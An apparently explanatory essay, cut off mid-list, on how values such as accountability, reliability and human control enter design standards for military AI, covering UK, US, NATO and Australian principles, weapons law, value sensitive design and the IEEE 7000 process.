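# Values in design standards for military AI: which to include, how to weigh them and who decides

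## How military AI is designed, bought and approved

Military AI is software that armed forces and defence ministries use for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or planning a supply route. Much of it learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and NATO have each published an ethical statement, a short and general list of the values or principles they say their AI will respect. The people who buy, build and test a particular system have to work out what the values require of it, and the values can conflict. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a system that is more robust than the alternative but less transparent.

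In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that made "Department of War" a secondary title for the US Department of Defense, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). Only Congress can change the legal name, and Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported in December that neither chamber's latest defence bill would do so. The legal name is therefore still "Department of Defense", and the text below uses it for the institution whichever title a document carries.

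### Back office, decision support and weapons

US defence department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the department had 378 uses of AI on record in February 2026. GAO published the figure that October in *Artificial Intelligence*. Uses of AI in defence fall roughly into back-office tools, decision support and autonomous weapons.

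Back-office AI does the administrative work that any large employer has. One example is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, used in a human-resources application. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also cited as JSP 936, covers such models. It leaves out public search engines, predictive text and office assistants whose output carries little risk. The ministry names direct implications for people, as well as the use of physical force, as a reason for extra governance.

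Decision-support tools give people information or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Other tools suggest courses of action or divide tasks between crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Their failures can be harder to notice than a robot driving into a wall, because a plausible but false report can lead an officer into a bad decision without anyone seeing why. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore advises teams to identify other sources of the same information, so that they can judge how much the AI influences its operator.

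An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human order. More broadly, an autonomous system receives a high-level goal and chooses among courses of action to reach it, while an automated one performs pre-programmed actions. The nearest British example is still a plan. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from ministers and senior officials to Ministry of Defence staff, announced a taskforce to deliver "swarms" of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. Whether these would count as autonomous weapons depends on what they carry and what they may do without human approval, and the letter specifies neither.

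The groups overlap. Software that recognises vehicles can point them out to an analyst, and much the same software can guide a munition.

### From purchase to retirement

Taddeo and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into six stages and say who is responsible for each. The *provider* supplies the technology or helps to design and build it. The *user* decides on, carries out and monitors its deployment, so users include the officials who order a system as well as the soldiers who operate it.

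Suppose a ministry wants a tool that finds vehicles in drone footage. At **procurement**, the user is accountable. Officials describe the task, ask whether AI suits it, write down what the tool must do and check the provider's qualifications. In Britain, capability planners, requirements managers and the Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for the programme, share this work. Taddeo and colleagues added this stage to an older five-stage model because a project can go wrong ethically before anyone has written code. The ministry may choose a solution out of proportion to the problem, or a provider that will not disclose how its product works.

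*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence still buys AI through a cycle built for ships, tanks and aircraft: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. Since April 2026, software and AI have had a three-month fast track. Contracts above £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The brief credits the reforms with making procurement faster but finds that they have not yet dealt with what is distinctive about AI.

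The user and the provider share responsibility for **design**. They decide what data the tool needs, how much risk is acceptable and which trade-offs to make in the algorithm. For example, they decide how many false alarms to accept from the vehicle finder so that it misses fewer vehicles. They also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the tool must work, such as certain terrain, weather and cameras.

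During **development**, engineers gather and label data and train the model. The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification, and gives the verification data to a separate team. Otherwise a model could do well on a test simply because it had been trained on the same data.

During **evaluation**, testers check whether the tool meets its written requirements (verification) and the user's actual need (validation). Under the British directive, the tests must reach the edges of the operational design domain, and the team must show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. Trials units take part, and the ministry's Defence AI Centre runs a pilot facility, the AI Model Arena, to test models in realistic missions under adversarial conditions.

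During **operation**, responsibility returns to the user. Operators and their commanders use the system, and the organisation monitors its performance and surroundings. When a British system moves from developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. If the system operates outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Monitoring and review matter more for AI than for most equipment because conditions can change from those reflected in a model's training data. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into service.

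At **retirement**, the user assesses the risks of switching the system off and archives its logs. Without logs, anyone who later investigates an error has little evidence.

Few projects pass through these stages just once and in order. An update sends the model back to training and evaluation, where testers have to check its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can erase what it previously did well. Taddeo and colleagues argue that whoever defines the lifecycle also defines where the ethical principles apply. If a ministry's lifecycle began at design, for example, the principles would not cover the earlier decision to buy AI.

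In the US Department of Defense, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues policy and guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The Government Accountability Office found in October 2026 that the officer's office still had trouble with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it define who does what in the forum where officials resolve such issues.

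### What each kind of rule can compel

At every stage, designers encounter documents that set out what they should respect. These documents vary considerably in how binding they are.

| Kind of rule | Example | Whom it binds | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical statement | The UK ministry's AI principles | Nobody in law; the ministry has given its word | Criticism and loss of trust |
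| Policy directive | The UK ministry's AI directive | The ministry's own staff | Superiors can withhold approval or halt the project |
| Technical standard | Defence Standard 00-055, on software safety | Those whom a directive, contract or law obliges to follow it | A breach of that directive, contract or law |
| Contract term | A clause giving the ministry access to training data | The parties who signed | A legal claim by the other party |
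| Law | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | States that have joined, and their forces | International responsibility of the state; for war crimes, prosecution of individuals |

The directive and the technical standard are both *design standards*, documents that set requirements for a system or the process of building it. Both allow some flexibility. In the British directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as the context allows. If a project cannot meet a requirement, the team may tailor it, provided that they assess and manage the added risk. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. The technical standard, Defence Standard 00-055, covers machine learning but no other form of AI.

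A directive cannot bind a private company, so the ministry passes its demands on through contracts. It orders its teams to make suppliers prove their competence. The wording on access to data and algorithms is weaker, requiring only that contracting conditions "should consider" the matter. CSIS adds that the ministry's standard conditions were developed for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A ministry that fails to ask for these may be unable to inspect or retrain a system it has paid for. Contract terms can also restrict the buyer, as when a supplier forbids certain uses of its model.

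Ethical statements have the least binding force. Taddeo and colleagues describe them as principles that organisations adopt voluntarily and that go beyond what the law requires. In practice, their force depends on whether they become part of a directive, a standard or a contract.

### Distinction, proportionality, precautions and the weapons review

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Much of it is set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Designers of military AI deal with three of its rules most often.

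*Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. For target-recognition software, this makes mistaking a civilian for a combatant far worse than the reverse, and how the software handles uncertainty becomes a legal matter as well as a technical one. If a tool displays its best guess with no sign of doubt, its operator cannot tell from the display when the presumption applies. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a camera may not capture the conduct needed to judge whether they are doing so.

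*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can improve the estimate of harm, but the law gives no ratio that a programmer could enter as the limit.

*Precautions* are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty affects design, because nobody can call off an attack by a machine that no longer accepts a stop command.

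Article 36 of the same treaty applies these rules to procurement. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, explains how to do this in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). Reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts the specific weapon, as with poison or blinding lasers. If none does, they test the weapon and its expected use against the general rules, including distinction and proportionality. If no rule covers the case, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

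Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions on its use. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces could hardly use lawfully among civilians. Reviewers who approve such a weapon should attach conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. They need to consider only normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be used unlawfully. The ICRC recommends reviewing a weapon as early as possible, and in any case before anyone uses it.

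How well Article 36 review fits AI is less certain. The guide covers weapons that a state buys off the shelf and existing weapons after a modification that alters their function. Retraining the model inside a weapon could well count as such a modification, and a model that changes every few weeks would then be hard to review under a procedure that lawyers designed for hardware. Human-resources software clearly falls outside Article 36. A system like Maven is harder to classify because it does not fire weapons but may influence what others fire at. In doubtful cases, the guide advises asking the reviewing authority.

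States follow different procedures for reviewing weapons, and some have none. Article 36 doesn't prescribe one, and in 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states that had set one up. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The ICRC says the duty to review weapons arguably applies even to states that haven't ratified the treaty, because no state may use illegal weapons and a state can hardly obey that ban without checking its weapons.

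A legal review can stop an unlawful weapon or restrict a dangerous one, but it does not determine which of two lawful designs to choose when one is more accurate and the other is easier to understand. It also gives no guidance to the buyer of a personnel system. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that its teams will "almost always" have to balance its principles against one another, and that a good result will look different in each case. Anyone who writes or applies a design standard for military AI therefore still has to work out which values belong in it, how to weigh them when they conflict, and who has the authority to decide.

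## Which values the official statements name, and where they come from

The United States, NATO and the United Kingdom published their lists of values for military AI between 2020 and 2022. The US Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* gives the five American principles, and NATO adopted six in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five and explains each in several paragraphs.

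*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop in Canberra and proposes five "facets", broad areas of inquiry with a question attached to each. It is not official policy, unlike the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026).

| Value | US (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) | Australian workshop (2020) | Australian policy (2026) |
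|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and Accountability | Responsibility | Responsibility | Accountable |
| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and Traceability | Understanding | Traceability | Explainable |
| Avoiding bias | Equitable | Bias Mitigation | Bias and Harm Mitigation | No facet | Bias and Harm Mitigation |
| Reliability | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Within Trust and Governance | Reliable and Secure |
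| Power to intervene | Governable | Governability | Within Responsibility | Governance | Separate requirement for controls |
| Obeying the law | Not in the list | Lawfulness | Stated as a foundation, outside the list | Law | Separate requirement |
| Effects on people | No principle | No principle | Human-Centricity | No facet | Human-centric |

### The same word for different things

The table makes the lists look more alike than they are. Traceability in the American list is largely about staff, since it requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology. Under the same word, Devitt and colleagues ask, "How are the actions of AI recorded?" If the vehicle finder kept perfect logs but its operators had no idea how it worked, it would satisfy the Australian question but not the American principle.

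The statements also treat responsibility differently. American personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", which describes how people should behave. The Australian Department of Defence wants every outcome to be "attributable to an identifiable Defence official" and requires staff to document each handover between such officials. The UK Ministry of Defence says its designated duty holders should not accept responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risk. An officer could cite that provision when refusing a system, and the American principle contains nothing similar.

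The American department promises to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The word "unintended" is deliberate, because the Defense Innovation Board, the outside advisers who proposed the principles, wanted systems "appropriately biased" towards finding enemy combatants. *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) quotes the board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* on why it left out the word "fairness": the department holds that "fights should not be fair". The board had also proposed avoiding bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", but the adopted text omits that phrase. The British ministry, by contrast, rules out "unfair bias or discrimination", and NATO mentions bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity.

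The most telling change is in the reliability principle. The board had recommended testing the "safety, security, and robustness" of AI systems, and NATO later used the same three words. The adopted American text, which AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces, replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness". A system that finds vehicles can be effective in the conditions its buyers expect but fail when an enemy drapes a patterned net over a truck. The word "robustness" covers such unexpected conditions more clearly than "effectiveness" does.

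Some values appear in only one list. Only the British ministry includes environmental effects or states that even "targets of military action" must be treated with respect. Only the Canberra workshop produced topics on protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation, and sovereign capability (a country's capacity to build and maintain its own systems). The board's draft of the American list also addressed escalation, calling for a way to switch off systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the department kept only "unintended behavior".

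### Which lists are still in force

The British and NATO lists of principles have not changed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still treats the five principles of 2022 as the basis of the ministry's policy. NATO restated its six principles in a revised AI strategy and also applies them to autonomous systems that use AI.

The standing of the American principles is less clear. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense adopted them by memorandum in February 2020 and the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021. The US Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) is a later memorandum about accelerating "Military AI Dominance". Defense One (2026), a trade publication, called the ethics principles "conspicuously absent" from it. The strategy also redefined responsible AI to include using models without usage policies that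 might limit lawful military applications. The department's 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection, but this archival label does not repeal the principles.

In October 2026, GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles, so they probably remain policy, though with weaker support. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that officials admitted projects do not always closely follow the guidelines. The rules for weapons may change again, because the president ordered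 an updated directive on autonomous weapons in June 2026, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*.

Outside NATO, the Australian Department of Defence presents its 2026 policy as implementing three international commitments. The first two are the Call to Action from the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, hosted by the Netherlands, and the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit, hosted by South Korea. The third is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. None of the three is a treaty, but the policy turns them into requirements for the department and the armed forces, from research to decommissioning. It also names parliamentary committees and the national auditor among the department's external overseers.

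### Military effectiveness

Effectiveness appears throughout these documents in two senses. In the narrower sense, a system is effective if it does its job. The American reliability principle concerns this kind of effectiveness, as does the Canberra participants' view that forces should deploy AI only after experiments, simulations and limited live trials. In the wider sense, effectiveness is one force's advantage over another. The Defense Innovation Board started from that advantage, calling it "essential to our national security", and offered ethical principles as part of the response.

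The UK Ministry of Defence gives the wider sense several roles. It is an aim, since the ministry intends to use AI to make all parts of defence more effective. It can also be an ethical reason in favour of a system, because the ministry thinks it might sometimes be unethical *not* to use AI. Finally, it competes with human life and wellbeing within the Human-Centricity principle, under which designers should prioritise them "while taking account of military necessity".

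Officials tend to play down the competition between values. The British ministry says that safe and responsible use "doesn't impede innovation", and the US department's 2022 plan for responsible AI rests on a similar idea, that trust overcomes hesitancy and speeds adoption. This is plausible for a tool that soldiers would otherwise refuse to use, but less so where human involvement slows the response. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than any person could react. It concludes that people can control such a system by setting its limits in advance, and that requiring live supervision might constrain performance for no good reason. That may be right for a ship at sea, but it still gives up live supervision in exchange for performance.

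Effectiveness, in the narrow sense of hitting the intended target, belongs in any list of values because a weapon that misses endangers people nearby. The case for listing military advantage is weaker, because advantage is usually the reason for building the system. A designer who also lists it as a value risks counting it twice, which would make risky options look better than they should.

### The grounds for a value

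A list of values is only as persuasive as the reasons for including them. The official statements appeal to several sources to justify their values, usually in a sentence or two.

**Law** has the strongest case for inclusion, because states have already bound themselves to it. NATO makes lawfulness a principle, while the British ministry treats existing legal obligations as a foundation that its principles neither change nor replace. But the law leaves many questions open. Taddeo and colleagues point out that the rules of armed conflict were developed around physical force. It is hard to say, for example, how much damage to data or online services would be disproportionate to a military aim.

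**Just war theory**, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight justly, underlies much of that law and can supply reasons where the law is unclear. Taddeo and colleagues use it to criticise the Defense Innovation Board's remark about unfair fights. They argue that a force can seek an advantage over its enemy and still fight justly, but that a force that drops the word "fairness" may come to think advantage excuses injustice. They also accuse the board of considering only unfairness to the department's own personnel. That seems too harsh, since the passage they quote also calls for minimising harm to civilians. Like the law, the tradition needs extending before it fits cyber operations, as they concede, and it is even less helpful for a personnel database.

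**Military professional ethics** starts from standards that soldiers already accept. *What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, a training page produced with the British ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, pairs each principle with core military values. For example, it pairs Human-Centricity with courage and respect for others, and Reliability with discipline, courage and excellence. This may well help officers to see the principles as their own, but it is a weak way to derive them. Integrity alone supports three of the five principles, and a value that fits so many can hardly explain why these five were chosen over others.

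**Human rights** protect people on every side and apply to office software as well as weapons, so they cover uses of AI that humanitarian law does not. They give the least guidance in combat. Devitt and colleagues describe human rights law as the general law in armed conflict and humanitarian law as the special law. Lawyers usually hold that the special law prevails where the two differ. NATO and the British ministry commit to human rights law only "as applicable".

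The last source is a **democratic mandate**. Armed forces act in their citizens' name, so the British ministry wants its technology to reflect the values of the society it represents. But the ministry worked out those values mainly with specialists. It consulted more than 100 expert stakeholders, including frontline personnel, over 18 months and appointed the members of its own ethics panel. It also argues that it would lose public consent if its AI were unethical, but this reason for keeping the public's trust comes from the ministry rather than the public.

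The Canberra workshop tried to avoid choosing a source by collecting claims and testing them for support. Of the 104 attendees, 56 used an online platform to enter 84 hypotheses about ethical AI and 227 pieces of evidence for or against them, and to cast 964 votes. A hypothesis became the basis of a topic only if it scored above 7 for weight of evidence, more than 80% of voters agreed with it, and it had more than two items of evidence and more than 11 contributors. The organisers then adjusted the results in consultation with defence officials and grouped them into the five facets. This method makes it unusually clear how a value came to be included, but it favours values that people agree on. Evidence against a hypothesis cancelled evidence for it, so a well-documented but disputed value could score close to zero and be excluded.

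### From ethical problems to five principles

Taddeo and colleagues set out their derivation in more detail than any of the official lists. They had ties to the British defence ministry, which paid for the research. Two of the four authors worked at Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, and Taddeo sat on the panel that advised on the ministry's own principles.

They first sort military AI by purpose. They reason that the same software can easily serve a new function, whereas a defence force's purposes are easier to identify and likely to last. They identify three purposes: support, such as logistics and network security; hostile action without physical force, chiefly cyber operations; and hostile action with physical force. Next they ask what could go wrong under each. Security software that recognises users by how they move a mouse threatens privacy. A system that helps officials judge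 a missile launch within minutes may pass on a hidden bias. Automated responses to a cyber attack could provoke a more severe one. The requirements accumulate, so a cyber weapon must meet those for support systems as well as its own.

The third step is to look for gaps in existing guidance. In 2021 the only principles they found from a defence institution were the American board's. They objected that "appropriate" human judgement was too vague, and that the board had neither set a minimum level of human control nor protected a person's ability to contest and override an AI's decision. They added that keeping records of what a system did mitigates the problem of opaque AI but doesn't solve it, since the records may not show why the system went wrong.

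Taddeo and colleagues end with five principles: justified and overridable uses, just and transparent systems and processes, human moral responsibility, meaningful human control, and reliable AI systems. The board had not defined the minimum for the fourth, so they require that a person who understands the system and its implications be able to disconnect it effectively and in time. Systems that nobody can recall after launch therefore fail. Under the most demanding standard, those in charge would have technical, legal and ethical training, so that their approval is more than a formality.

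Their account of responsibility is more contentious. Where someone made a bad decision, they assign blame through the chain of command. Where harm arises from many innocent actions by designers, suppliers and operators, they hold everyone in the network fully responsible regardless of intent, much like strict liability in law, to make all of them more careful. This is hard to reconcile with the Australian policy, which makes one identifiable official accountable for each system at each stage. If a dozen organisations are all fully responsible, each may expect another to act, and an investigator still has to decide whom to question first.

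The derivation lets readers check the reasons for each value, which the official lists rarely do. It doesn't show that these are the only five. Privacy is among the problems the paper identifies, yet none of the principles is named after it, and other researchers could group the same problems differently. The paper also defers AI used with physical force to later work. The British ministry applies its principles to everything from office work to combat, so this derivation cannot justify them in combat, where the most lives are at stake.

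### Do a force's own troops belong on the list?

None of the lists has a principle for protecting one's own troops, though this is one of the most common reasons for buying military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's policy mentions force protection and reduced risk to personnel as opportunities, separately from its values. The British ministry comes closer, because its Human-Centricity principle covers its own personnel along with civilians and targets.

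The case for including troops is strong, because they have the same claim to life as anyone else and the state that sends them into danger owes them particular care. Taddeo and colleagues report an objection from the debate on autonomous weapons, that leaders who risk fewer soldiers may go to war more readily. This concern supports caution about starting wars, but it hardly justifies giving a convoy worse sensors.

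More seriously, a design can protect soldiers by moving the danger to civilians. Suppose a convoy uses a vehicle finder to detect attackers. If its designers lower the alarm threshold, it will miss fewer attackers but flag more civilian cars, and nervous soldiers may shoot at some of them. Just war theory, like the legal rule of proportionality, limits such harm even when it is unintended, so soldiers' safety can't justify every extra false alarm.

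The British wording allows a designer to count the soldiers' safety as part of either "military necessity" or human life. The first option treats their safety as a military interest to be weighed against human life. It is better to count it as part of human life, so that the designer weighs the soldiers' lives alongside those of the people in the cars and has to state how many more civilians may be put at risk to protect the convoy. Troops therefore belong on the list under human life, and a separate entry for them would count the same lives twice.

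## How a value is turned into a design requirement

According to the value-neutrality thesis, technology is neither good nor bad, and only its uses have moral value. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, connects the thesis with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". If it is right, values such as accountability belong in the training of soldiers and officials, and engineers can ignore them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

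1. An object does nothing good or bad until someone uses it.
2. People can use the same object well or badly. One rifle can defend a village or kill the people in it.
3. The object is the same in both cases, so the moral difference must lie in the user's choice.
4. Good and bad therefore belong to users and uses, and the object is neutral.

Value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop in the early 1990s, rests on the opposite view, that people put values into technology when they design it, whether or not they mean to. Its supporters can accept the second premise but reject the third, because a designer's choices also affect what happens when someone uses the object. Boshuijzen-van Burken compares two kinds of safety catch. On an M16 rifle, the soldier has to move a lever from "safe" before firing. Some pistols have the catch inside the trigger, which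 protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots. But this design also removes the short delay of moving a lever, which might have saved the person being aimed at.

The designer who sets the vehicle finder's alarm threshold likewise shifts risk between soldiers and civilians before any operator turns the finder on. The first premise is also harder to defend for autonomous weapons, because no user chooses the target at the moment of attack.

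If the choice of a threshold predictably affects who gets hurt, the designer should justify that choice. A defender of neutrality can argue that the values still lie in human choices and not in the technology itself. That may be true, but a design standard only needs designers' choices to involve values, which the defender already accepts.

### Three investigations

Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and how to treat conflicts between them. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected when others use it. For the vehicle finder, the analysts at the screen are direct stakeholders and the drivers in the footage are indirect ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken warns that a team that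 defines "autonomous system" narrowly may never consult the users whose tasks fall outside that definition.

In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, observation or surveys to find out what stakeholders think and do. They may also use value scenarios, which are imagined stories about the technology in use, to identify misuses and long-term effects that a technical description would miss. In the technical investigation, they examine how an existing design helps or hinders the values, or how a new design could support them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) stress in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* that the three investigations overlap and repeat. For example, a team may return to its conceptual work after a prototype reveals a conflict.

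The same value can require different behaviour in civilian and military settings. *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that meets an unexpected obstacle. Engineers would normally teach a self-driving car to brake or swerve for a pedestrian, even if this makes its passengers late. A military designer might teach a vehicle to push past parked cars and keep moving, because stopping could expose the people inside to an ambush. The article also criticises value sensitive design for tending to assume that everyone shares the same values, and calls for a version that allows for cultural differences.

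### Accountability, from the value to the screen

Designers can record the result of these investigations in a value hierarchy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, who take the scheme from a 2013 work by Van de Poel, describe three levels. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, the properties or capabilities the technology should have to support a value. Design requirements are at the bottom. For example, stakeholders in one setting may decide that privacy means informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Engineers can then implement informed consent as an opt-in, so that the system processes a person's data only with their explicit permission.

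A lower level does not follow logically from a higher one. In another setting, the same three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant to privacy. People can reasonably disagree about them, and the diagram makes that disagreement specific. From the bottom up, each entry exists "for the sake of" the one above it, whether as a means to it, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that makes it possible, or a way to remove an obstacle to it.

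IoF2020, a European project on digital farming, explains the method with an example about an armed autonomous drone, which it credits to the researcher Verdiesen. The starting value is accountability, and the first norm is transparent decision-making. The requirements derived from this norm are that the system must show its decision tree, the variables behind its proposals and its sensor data, such as images of the site. The variables include the expected collateral damage of each possible attack, which helps the user to judge proportionality. The images help the user to check that the system has distinguished soldiers from civilians. The table below follows one branch of this hierarchy and adds a possible test.

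| Level | Content | What this step adds | What this step loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Accountability | | |
| Norm | Transparent decisions | The assumption that people who can see the reasons can assign responsibility | The person who must answer, and the body that can demand an answer |
| Design requirement | Show the operator the variables behind a proposed strike | A choice of variables and a way to estimate each one | Any consideration that nobody has made into a variable |
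| Test | Every estimate appears before the operator can approve the strike | A pass mark | Whether the operator reads and understands the estimates |

The first step leaves out more of the value than any later step. If several officers share one login and one of them approves a strike, even a perfect display would not let investigators tell who approved it. IoF2020 suggests that when a design cannot realise every value, its developers can change the social setting in which people use it. Here, a ministry could require a named official to approve each strike, which may be a better remedy than improving the software.

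The second step brings in assumptions that have little to do with accountability. Software can show the expected collateral damage only if someone has chosen how to estimate it, including how many people to assume are in a building at night. The operator sees a single figure and can easily forget the choices behind it. The decision tree is also a problem because many current AI systems do not work through a tree of explicit rules. The displayed tree would be a simplified reconstruction that might not match how the system reached its proposal.

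An investigator needs this information after the strike, just as an operator needs it beforehand, so the example includes a second norm, insight into the algorithm. This norm requires a readable version of the algorithm and a way to download the changes machine learning has made to it, so that an independent body such as a war crimes tribunal can study them.

### The IEEE 7000 process

Value sensitive design leaves teams a lot of freedom in how they proceed. In September 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published a stricter procedure as the standard IEEE 7000-2021. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how it works. Spiekermann and Winkler both helped write the standard, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the project.

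The team first describes the system and where people will use it. A specialist called the Value Lead then guides the project team and a broad group of stakeholders through three questions from moral philosophy. If people used the system at scale, which values would it help or harm? How would it change the character of the people it affects in the long run? And which of the team's own principles that they would want to preserve in society does it affect? In cultures with another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question drawn from that tradition.

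Value Leads keep existing lists of principles out of this stage, because a list can narrow what people notice. Spiekermann and Winkler support this with a student exercise on a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group read no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, and found helpfulness to be the most important value. This suggests that lists can narrow attention, but the second group's findings could be due to the visit rather than the missing list. The rule is also awkward for a ministry, because it has already published a list and expects projects to follow it.

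In one exercise, students used the questions to find 54 ways a Viennese telemedicine platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The Value Lead groups such findings into *core values*, which people want for their own sake, and *value qualities*, the specific ways a core value is expressed or undermined in that setting. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the Value Lead adds what they missed, drawing on law and philosophy.

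Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values to set priorities for development, using seven criteria. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation must not use people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to accept responsibility for the priorities according to their own principles. The other criteria concern the organisation's stated ethics, its business mission, the environment and existing ethical guidelines. At this stage, the published lists and the law can move a value such as privacy back up the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler say the process doesn't treat core values as trade-offs. But developers have limited time and money, so a value near the bottom of the ranking may well lose out to those above it.

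The team next turns each pair of core value and value quality into an *ethical value requirement*, which may be technical or organisational and should be precise enough to test. It asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. A numbered chain in a document called the Value Register links every control back to its value, so an auditor can see years later why the team included or dropped a feature.

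*How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) applies the process to an imagined uncrewed version of the Gepard air-defence tank. Innere Führung is the moral code of the German armed forces, which commits soldiers to the constitution and to their own conscience. Hofstetter and Verbovszky interviewed ten officers, a sample they call non-representative. They start from human dignity as a core value and derive the value quality that a human must authorise fire. This leads to three features: a display of the probability that the target is a legitimate enemy (98.9% in their example), a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful, and a button that hands the target over to the AI. One threat is that the countdown may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so developers might have to test it on data outside the known data sets.

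Each step in this chain is reasonable, but the resulting screen may hurry a person into firing. The countdown gives useful information, but respecting dignity does not require time pressure. A tester can measure whether the countdown is accurate but not whether the weapon respects dignity, so Hofstetter and Verbovszky go too far when they say that testable requirements make the ethics of an AI measurable. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) themselves list the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is as one of the method's challenges.

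The German study also shows how the ranking might work in defence. Stakeholders approve the tables that link their statements to core values, but those who set the priorities must consider the manufacturer's mission and its "justified economic interests". A supplier could therefore influence how values are ranked for a weapon it hopes to sell. The standard's drafters were divided over whether it should apply to defence systems, and the vote was very close. Hofstetter, who was the Value Lead of the project behind the study, considers the standard fully applicable to them.

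The process works best when it starts early. In the telemedicine case, managers had already fixed the purpose of the business and were less willing to change it. The technical head of a UNICEF platform estimated that the method changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. In defence, starting early means starting at procurement, before officials have decided what to buy.

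### The Australian and American question sheets

Most projects will not adopt a whole engineering process, and defence researchers and officials have devised lighter tools. After the Canberra workshop, its organisers drew up three. The first is a checklist with six items, under which a team must:

- describe the military context
- explain which decisions the AI supports
- explain how it works with its human operators and how the team will guard against misuse
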